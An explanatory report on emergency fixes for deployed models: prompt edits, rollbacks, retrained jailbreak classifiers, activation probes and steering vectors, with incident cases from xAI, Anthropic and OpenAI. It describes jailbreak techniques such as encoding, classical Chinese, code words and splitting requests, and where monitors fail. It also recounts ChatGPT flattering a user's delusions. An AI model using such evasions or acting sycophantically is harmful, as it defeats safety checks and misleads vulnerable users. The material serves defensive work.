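xAI had already had trouble with edited prompts twice that year. In February 2025 an engineer instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Then, at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation, according to the company statement that VentureBeat reproduces. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, but xAI gave reporters no explanation for more than a day.

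xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review. It promised stricter checks on prompt changes and, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports, a team to watch around the clock for incidents that its automated systems had missed. It also began to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could review them.

None of this prevented the July incident. A code change brought back the disused instructions, so a rule about who may edit the prompt did not stop them. Willison points out that the line about offending people did not appear in the prompts xAI had published, so outsiders could not have spotted it there. xAI had promised constant monitoring, but the change went live at 11 pm and staff noticed its effects only the next morning. A company would do better to log the complete text that reaches the model, after all the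 software has added its part, and to raise an alert when that text changes unexpectedly.

Careful testing does not remove the risk either. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail, and text between actions to 25 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company had tested the change for several weeks without finding any regression. When users complained that the quality of Claude's work had fallen, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

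Two other changes to the software around the model had been causing similar complaints since March. One lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. The other contained a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

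| Change outside the weights | Went live | Corrected | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: unauthorised edit to the prompt | 14 May 2025 | By the next day | About a day at most |
| Grok: disused instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July, when xAI paused replies | 16 hours |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: bug that discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
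| Claude Code: limit on length in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Engineers could have reversed any of these changes quickly once they knew the cause. How long users were exposed depended mostly on how obvious the fault was. Users saw Grok's posts and complained within hours, but a slightly worse programming assistant could stay in use for weeks before Anthropic knew what to fix.

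A company can edit a system prompt quickly in an emergency partly because the change doesn't need the tests and approvals that a new model does, so a mistake can reach users as fast as a correction. To reduce this risk, Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and it will add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that could make the model less capable. Someone editing a prompt in an emergency can't do all of this, but they can have a colleague read the new text, run a short set of prepared tests, and set a date to review the edit so that a hurried sentence doesn't stay in the prompt indefinitely.

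### What a prompt edit can correct

Prompt edits work well when a model lacks a fact, since retraining it to add one paragraph of news would make little sense. For example, Anthropic suspended and restored Fable 5 after collecting the training data for a later model, Claude Opus 5, so Opus 5 might have denied that the suspension happened. Willison found that Anthropic had put a short notice in Opus 5's system prompt with the dates and a link to its statement.

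System prompt edits are also well suited to specific, visible habits. Breunig (2025) compared successive versions of Claude's prompt and found a new line in Claude Sonnet 4's telling the model never to start a response by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. He thinks OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o inspired it. He also found that Anthropic had dropped some of the previous prompt's fixes, such as instructions for counting the letters in a word, and that the new model handled these tasks without them. He concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the corrections into the new model, which would make the old prompt lines a temporary fix for the months before its release.

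However, a system prompt instruction about how to open a reply does not make a model less inclined to agree with a patient who wants to stop taking his tablets. The pseudonymous AI researcher roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is hard to prompt a model out of deeply ingrained traits such as its writing style or overall worldview. Researchers hope to change tendencies of this kind with steering vectors.

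A prompt also corrects only the products that use it. When OpenAI edits ChatGPT's prompt, an insurer that uses the same model through the API with its own prompt does not get the correction. The provider may be able to reach these customers by adding text to their requests. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 knew the current date even when he called it through the API without supplying the date, which means that OpenAI was already adding text of its own. A provider could put an emergency instruction there and reach every customer at once. But this would change products that the provider had never tested, and their owners might not know why their assistants had started to behave differently.

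### When rollback fails

Rollback doesn't fix a fault that the earlier version shares. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless but well-documented example. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit became more noticeable in later models, and OpenAI traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, and the habit had spread to responses without it.

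By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started to train GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins too often. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 would have achieved little, since it had the same habit. Going back to a version before GPT-5.1 would have lost about half a year of improvements. OpenAI instead added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming agent, forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back, so the habit is evidently still in the weights.

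The same problem limited the GPT-4o rollback, with more serious consequences. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's belief that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. One case cannot show how common such conversations were. But OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the rollback probably returned users to a milder form of the same fault.

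An earlier version may also have worse faults of its own. Suppose the insurer's new model gives bad advice because it agrees with patients too readily, but the old one reveals other people's medical records in response to a jailbreak now circulating online. Before rolling back, the insurer would have to compare how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does. Rolling back would also undo the new version's other improvements. OpenAI's April update, for example, was meant to make better use of memory and fresher data as well as user feedback.

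One compromise is to send only some requests to the older model. RANE (2026) reports that when Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, it announced that the model would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. This keeps the new model available for everything else, but it requires software to identify which requests to redirect, and any request the software misclassifies goes to the wrong model.

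A developer cannot roll back copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's machines, and the people running them may never hear that the new version has a fault. Any other fix made centrally has the same limits.

Finally, customers may already depend on the new version. Anthropic says that each model behaves slightly differently and that it spends time before a release adjusting Claude Code to suit the new one. Its customers presumably do the same with their own software. If the provider then restores the old model, it will run with prompts and tools tuned for its successor. Some agents will also be halfway through a task when the provider switches models. The older model may not be able to use the notes and reasoning that the newer one stored, and could lose track of why it was doing something, much as Claude did when the bug discarded its reasoning. Letting agents finish their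 current tasks before the switch avoids this, but the faulty model then runs for longer and can still take irreversible actions.

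## Updating the classifiers that screen requests and answers

Updating a classifier avoids most of the work that makes a rollback slow, and engineers can retrain one in hours. They usually do this in response to a new jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks and plans to improve its defences each time.

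The fastest change is to lower the classifier's threshold for blocking. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than those for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company accepts that this will sometimes block harmless work such as debugging code.

A lower threshold does little against a jailbreak that the classifier scores as harmless. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, an openly available classifier, detected 50% of unfamiliar jailbreaks that wrapped the request in innocent-looking instructions, 20% of those that hid it in program code and 12% of those that encoded it as a string of letters and digits (Base64). Engineers usually have to retrain the classifier to close gaps like these.

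### From a new jailbreak to an updated classifier

Updating a classifier begins with collecting examples, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several ways to find them. The company pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for a jailbreak that works on many questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also checks conversations offline, where it can use more powerful classifiers because no user is waiting for the result.

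Staff then have to judge how urgent the problem is. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that rates each one by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A powerful jailbreak that is already public would score near the top.

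Next, engineers use a language model to write many variants of the prompt that use the same trick to make different harmful requests, because a classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to recognise only that prompt. The training data also needs harmless requests in the same style. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, dealt with a jailbreak that rewrote requests in classical Chinese. Sangfor rewrote harmless requests in the same way so that the classifier would not learn to treat classical Chinese itself as dangerous.

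The engineers then fine-tune the classifier (train it further) on this new data. Its scores may no longer be comparable with the old ones, so they also choose a new threshold, often the one at which the classifier refuses the same share of harmless requests as before. Otherwise, they could not tell whether it had learned to recognise the jailbreak or was just blocking more requests of every kind.

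Before the new classifier blocks anything, the company can run it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic without affecting users. On a busy service, even an hour of this gives a good estimate of how many requests the classifier would block. The company can then release it in stages, like any other fix.

A provider with many products may also need to know which ones to protect first. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared models by their answers to a small set of prompts. They could identify the most susceptible of 79 models fairly accurately with about 2% of the prompts a full evaluation needs.

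### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an update can work when a company has seen very few examples of a jailbreak. Its benchmark uses six kinds of attack, including one that encodes the request in a cipher and another that leads the conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. The benchmark gives a defence a few successful examples of each kind, then tests it on new attacks in the same form and on an unseen variant. For ciphers, the examples use the Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the unseen variant uses Morse code.

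The researchers compared five defences. For each, they measured the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer) and how often the system refused harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Defence | How it works | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains an input classifier further on jailbreaks, variants and harmless prompts | Best on familiar attacks and on unseen variants |
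| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the jailbreaks | Strong after one example, but much weaker on unseen variants |
| Embedding | A simple classifier scores a numerical summary of each prompt | Also lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks with each request | Lost less of its effect on unseen variants than regex |
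| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder about safety to the user's message | Sometimes did better on unseen variants, but gained little from extra examples |

For guard fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues used Llama-Guard-2-8B, a classifier with 8 billion weights, to protect three chat models. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 variants for each kind of jailbreak. This gave about 6,000 harmful prompts for most of the chat models, and the researchers added an equal number of harmless ones. They trained the classifier on this data once, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. They then reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

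After a single example of each kind of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% for attacks in the same form and by 93.6% for unseen variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but they were measured on WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training prompts. Peng and colleagues think the classifier's adaptation to that collection partly explains the small rise. An insurer whose patients ask about overdoses and needles might see many more such refusals.

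When the researchers only repeated the one observed example during training, guard fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across familiar and unseen attacks. With the full set of generated variants, the rate was about 1.3%. Some variants were faulty, including one that was meant to be a request for a bomb made from household items but was instead a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. If engineers label prompts like this as harmful, the classifier may learn to block reasonable questions, so they need to check the generated data before using it.

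The benchmark measures how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours it takes. It also assumes that the company can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that a rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can do serious damage. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it argues that someone building a weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, giving it time to notice and respond. That argument doesn't apply to a patient who wants to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, because one bad answer could be enough to cause harm.

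### How long an update takes in practice

Companies have since used this approach in live products, and Ming and colleagues give unusually precise timings for one of them, Sangfor. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Software then takes about five hours to generate 4,000 training samples and another three to check them and choose the most useful. Training takes six hours on eight high-end AI chips, bringing the total to about 16 hours, or about 24 if the classifier needs a further round of corrective training. Sangfor's older process, in which people labelled the data, took 40 to 90 hours.

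The new classifier must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, on a measure that combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Its score on any earlier threat must not drop by more than five points. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model on all the accumulated data, so it can discard a bad version without affecting the next.

Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models generating the training data handled poorly. An update can also correct over-blocking. In one test, Sangfor's original classifier wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests, and the updated version flagged under 2%.

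Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to address. Sangfor's figure of 16 hours is shorter, but its classifiers presumably need less testing than Anthropic's, which are meant to block help with weapons. Sangfor's figure also excludes the time before anyone noticed the threat and, it seems, the final release review.

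These timings make a retrained classifier a poor tool for the first hours of an incident. In the earlier 24-hour example, an update that took 16 hours would arrive eight hours after the activation patch and eight hours before the rollback finished. An update that took 24 hours would prevent no harm before the rollback, but could still help if the older model had the same weakness.

Some developers try to avoid retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to its classifier's knowledge bases. This should be faster, but the system chooses datasets partly by popularity and has no human check, so an attacker might be able to plant misleading examples. Sangfor keeps a person in its process partly to make such attacks harder.

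### Why false alarms call for a second check

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations makes extra work for staff, but a classifier with the same error rate blocks those conversations. The product described earlier has 10 million conversations an hour, 1,000 of them harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones would block 900 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones each hour, so only about one block in twelve would be correct.

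The company could instead send the flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier. If this second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, the company blocks 855 harmful conversations and about 200 harmless ones. It lets 45 more harmful conversations through, but four in five of its blocks are now correct. The company can use an expensive classifier for the second check because it runs on only about one conversation in a thousand.

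A second check also lets the company lower the first classifier's threshold. Suppose the first classifier then catches 98% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. After the same second check, the company blocks 931 harmful conversations and about 2,000 harmless ones. That is more harmful conversations and fewer harmless ones than it would block using the first classifier alone at its original threshold.

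| Method | Harmful conversations blocked per hour | Harmless conversations blocked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 900 | About 10,000 |
| The same classifier with a second check | 855 | About 200 |
| A lower first threshold with a second check | 931 | About 2,000 |

The 2% in this example is optimistic. It applies to conversations the first classifier has already wrongly flagged, and if both classifiers make the same mistakes, the second will wrongly flag far more than 2% of them. A company therefore gains more from a second check that works differently from the first.

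### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system, which starts from written rules called a constitution. The rules list harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for every category, and software then translates and rephrases them and disguises them with known jailbreaking techniques. To cover a new kind of harm, staff can edit the rules and generate new training data.

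The system has an input classifier and an output classifier, which scores the answer at every token and can stop it partway through. In automated tests on jailbreaks held back from training, the protected model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals an hour on a service with 10 million hourly requests.

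Human testers of an earlier prototype also found a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed the bug.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past this design. In some, the attacker split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. In others, the attacker told the model to use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the older pair.

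To reduce the computation needed for screening, Anthropic added a linear probe, like the formula in the first section, that uses activations the main model has already computed. The probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were also more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so the second check is more likely to catch what the first misses.

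Anthropic ran the new system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with Anthropic's earlier designs:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
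|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing power, using about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The gain in security is less certain, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the first row, testers would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system also refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it.

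In roughly 1,700 hours of work, no tester found a universal jailbreak (one that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions) for the final system. Experts working outside the paid testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Probes at Google DeepMind and Reflection AI

Google DeepMind has also put probes into products that use its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work. When choosing thresholds, they treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

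Long prompts were their main difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless words barely changes the result. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They compared both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier.

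| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
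| Attacks that another model hid in a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model and performs nearly as well overall. But a company could hardly use it alone to block requests, because wrongly flagging 0.7% of 10 million ordinary requests an hour would mean 70,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

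A more recent probe is designed to locate the harmful part of a long session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built it for a model from their company, Reflection AI, and trained it on over a million labelled passages from sessions in which a model used tools. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and produces a new score at every token.

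At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a general language model instructed to do the same job caught 72.7%. Those harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. The probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the model. The probe cut the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so a determined attacker would probably do better. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output speed by 4.8% when it ran on the same chips as the model and by 0.6% when it ran on a separate chip.

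### Why a probe is easier to ship than a steering vector

A mistake in a probe does less damage than a mistake in a steering vector. A probe only reads the activations, so any conversation that stays below the threshold gets the same answer it would have got without the probe. A bad probe mainly does harm by causing false refusals, which a company can count. A steering vector changes the answers and may make some of them worse in ways that no monitor measures.

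Shadow mode works well for a probe for the same reason. The company can record the probe's scores for an hour and see which conversations it would have blocked. To test a steering vector this way, the company would have to generate a second answer to every request, which roughly doubles the computation, and someone would still have to judge which answer is better.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) first used a model's internal activations to detect jailbreaks, which did not affect its answers. They then made a small Llama model skip the layers where signs of a jailbreak were strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks but preserved normal behaviour on only 94% of harmless prompts. A 6% failure rate on 10 million harmless conversations would affect 600,000 of them. Skipping layers is cruder than adding a vector, so a well-made vector may do less damage, but the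 company would have to test that before releasing the vector.

Engineers can also train a rough probe quickly from very few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using one to ten harmful examples. The probes generally did better with hundreds or thousands of harmless examples than with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, and a company has plenty of harmless conversations to use.

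In their spam test, doubling the number of harmful examples with generated ones helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Increasing the number ten or twenty times with generated examples made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text. Peng and colleagues had found that up to 1,000 variants helped, but they were training a much larger classifier on more varied material, so an engineer building an emergency probe should test several amounts of generated data. Spam is also easy to detect, and Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving at around a million labelled passages. A probe built from a few examples is therefore best used to pass conversations to a second check.

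Engineers have to fit each probe to a particular model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how a probe can fail when a company updates the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. A rollback can cause the same problem, so a company that restores last month's model should also restore last month's probe. A classifier that works only on text depends less on the model and may need no change.

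### What classifiers handle badly

Classifiers work best when the harm is visible in one request or answer. Sangfor's system handles only single requests and single exchanges, and the probe Google DeepMind selected missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns. Alfano and colleagues found that detection became less accurate later in long sessions, and that their probe recognised harmful requests more reliably than harmful help from the model. An attacker can also split a task across separate conversations that are each harmless on their own. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time cannot detect this, which is one reason companies also monitor whole agent sessions and accounts.

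Flattery is also hard to screen for, because Anthropic can write a rule against explaining how to purify a restricted chemical much more easily than one against agreeing too much. "Well done, that took courage" is a kind answer to a patient who has given up smoking but a dangerous one to a patient who has stopped taking blood-pressure tablets. People labelling examples would often disagree about milder cases, and the classifier would learn their inconsistencies. The harm may also build up gradually without any single answer that clearly deserves to be blocked, as it did over the weeks in which ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions.

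The insurer could still train a classifier for a narrow part of the problem, such as answers that endorse stopping a prescribed medicine. That would prevent some of the worst cases, but the assistant would keep flattering patients about their diets, symptoms and home remedies.

Even with a perfect flattery classifier, the company would have only poor options for handling flagged answers. If 5% of answers were too flattering, blocking them would interrupt half a million conversations an hour on the example product, many over something trivial. The company could instead have the model write a new answer to replace each flagged one, but the same weights would often produce more flattery.

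## Building a patch that changes the model's activations

An activation patch acts while the model is still writing, so it can weaken the tendency to flatter instead of catching flattering answers afterwards. In its simplest form, the patch is one list of several thousand numbers, plus a line of arithmetic that the server runs at one or more layers for every token. Engineers spend most of their effort choosing the examples used to compute those numbers and finding settings that reduce the fault without making other answers worse. For the insurer's assistant, the model's provider does this work.

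### From an incident to a steering vector

Engineers begin by gathering contrasting examples. For the flattering assistant, they would collect messages from patients who want to stop taking a medicine and pair each with two answers, one that praises the decision and one that warns against it. The faulty model can usually write both if the engineers change its instructions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) produced 50 such pairs for dishonesty. Each system prompt gave the model a job and a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and ended by telling it either to report the truth or to deflect. The two prompts in each pair differed only in that last instruction, so the activations should differ mainly in honesty and much less in topic.

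Closely matched harmful and harmless examples do not always give the most effective vector. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried two kinds of harmless example with Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful question, the resulting vector cut unsafe answers about hate, harassment and violence from 80% to 65%. When the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, the figure fell to zero. The second vector may owe part of its effect to differences of subject. If so, it would be too imprecise for a fault confined to one subject. A team with an hour to spare could try both.

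Next, the engineers run each example through the model and record the activations at every layer. Each token has its own list of numbers, so they average over the tokens in each answer, then over the good answers and the bad answers separately. Subtracting the good average from the bad one gives a vector that points towards the fault. Herbster and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier, much like a probe, and used its weights as the direction. This direction was close to the difference of averages at every layer, so a team in a hurry probably loses little by just subtracting.

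The engineers then choose where to apply the vector and how strongly. If the change is too weak, the fault persists, and if it is too strong, the model writes incoherent text. They have to find the right setting by trial and error, and a setting that worked for another team may not work for them. Herbster and colleagues got their best results with Llama-3.3-70B at layers 26 and 29 of 80. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and vector on the same model and got its best results at layers 56 to 71.

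Last, the engineers test the patch on examples they kept out of the first step, to see whether the fault has become rarer. They need a wider set of tests to find out what else the patch changes.

### The formulas and a worked example

A real model has thousands of numbers per token, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (3, 1, 2) for flattering answers and (1, 1, 0) for sound ones. The difference is (2, 0, 2). Dividing it by its length, about 2.83, gives *d* = (0.707, 0, 0.707), a direction of length 1 that points towards flattery.

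The product *h · d* measures how far a token's activations, *h*, lie in that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The flattering average scores 3.54 and the sound one scores 0.71. A new token with activations (4, 2, 0) scores 2.83, which is closer to the flattering average. Another with activations (1, 5, 0) scores 0.71, the same as the sound average.

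Addition computes *h + αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. Using *d* as the vector and −2 as the strength pushes every token away from flattery by the same amount. The first token becomes (2.59, 2, −1.41), and the second, which needed no correction, becomes (−0.41, 5, −1.41).

Removal computes *h − (h · d)d*, which subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *d*. The first token becomes (2, 2, −2), and its score drops to zero. Removal also changes the second token, though less than addition does, because sound answers normally have a small positive score, which removal sets to zero.

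Gating applies either method only when a test passes. For addition, the formula becomes *h + gαv*, where *g* is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. With a threshold of 1.5, the software changes the first token, which passes the test, and leaves (1, 5, 0) unchanged.

Capping computes *h − max(h · d − τ, 0)d*, where *τ* is the highest score allowed. With *τ* = 1.0, the first token's score is 1.83 too high, so the software subtracts 1.83 times *d* and gets about (2.71, 2, −1.29). The second token's score is below *τ*, so the token stays the same.

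| Method | (4, 2, 0) becomes | (1, 5, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with strength −2 | (2.59, 2, −1.41) | (−0.41, 5, −1.41) |
| Removal | (2, 2, −2) | (0.5, 5, −0.5) |
| Removal with a gate at 1.5 | (2, 2, −2) | (1, 5, 0) |
| Cap at 1.0 | (2.71, 2, −1.29) | (1, 5, 0) |

Gated removal and capping look alike here but behave differently near their limits. With a limit of 1.5, gated removal takes away the whole score of a token that scores 1.51 but doesn't change one that scores 1.49. A cap barely changes the score of a token just above it. Small errors in setting the limit therefore matter less with a cap, and such errors are likely when engineers have only an hour to choose it.

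### Steering only the conversations that need it

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a gated patch that makes a model refuse some kinds of request. The software compares the model's activations with a condition vector to decide whether a prompt is harmful. If it is, the software adds a behaviour vector that produces a refusal.

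To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a willing answer, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. To build the condition vector, they had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They extracted both vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. An automated search then tried different layers and thresholds to find the test that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the test identifies a prompt as harmful, the software keeps adding the behaviour vector until the answer ends.

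Lee and colleagues tested the patch on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Refusals rose as follows for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which its developer had trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The patch therefore brought weakly protected models close to the level of a carefully trained one. The gain also levelled off after a fairly small number of examples, which is convenient for a team that has only just discovered a fault. (A rise of 1.4 percentage points in false refusals, as with Hermes 2 Pro, would still mean 140,000 an hour on the service with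 10 million hourly conversations.)

The prompts in that test asked for harmful things fairly directly. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to an incident in *PatchBench*. They collected 50 jailbreaks that had already worked on each model and wrote 19 variants of each, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. On four small models, they tested CAST and three other steering methods. Of those three, plain steering adds a refusal vector to every conversation, AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to a signal of harmfulness, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected. The table shows the share of the original jailbreaks and their variants that each model refused.

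| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40.1% | 32.2% | 31.2% | 18.2% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 67.5% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 73.2% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 77.2% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Plain steering | 95.6% | 89.9% | 88.4% | 87.1% |

Every method helped a great deal, but with CAST the models still answered between a sixth and two-fifths of these prompts. A provider facing a jailbreak that elicits weapon instructions would not accept CAST as its only defence. Plain steering blocked more of the prompts on most models, but it also made them refuse many harmless prompts with similar wording.

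A gate can also be partly open. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Apple that trains a small classifier at each layer to estimate how much each token resembles the unwanted behaviour. The software then mixes the original activation, *h*, with the steered version, *T(h)*, in proportion to that estimate, *g*, using the formula *(1 − g)h + gT(h)*. With removal as the steering method and an estimate of 0.9, the token (4, 2, 0) from the example would become (2.2, 2, −1.8). With an estimate of 0.05, the token (1, 5, 0) would barely change.

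In Apple's tests on toxic language, the method reduced toxicity more than CAST and AlphaSteer did while preserving more of the model's performance. It also adds almost no computation. For each token, the classifier needs about two operations per number in the activations. For a model with 13 billion weights in 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token, that is about 10,000 operations, compared with some 650 million for a single layer.

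### Correcting an answer without refusing

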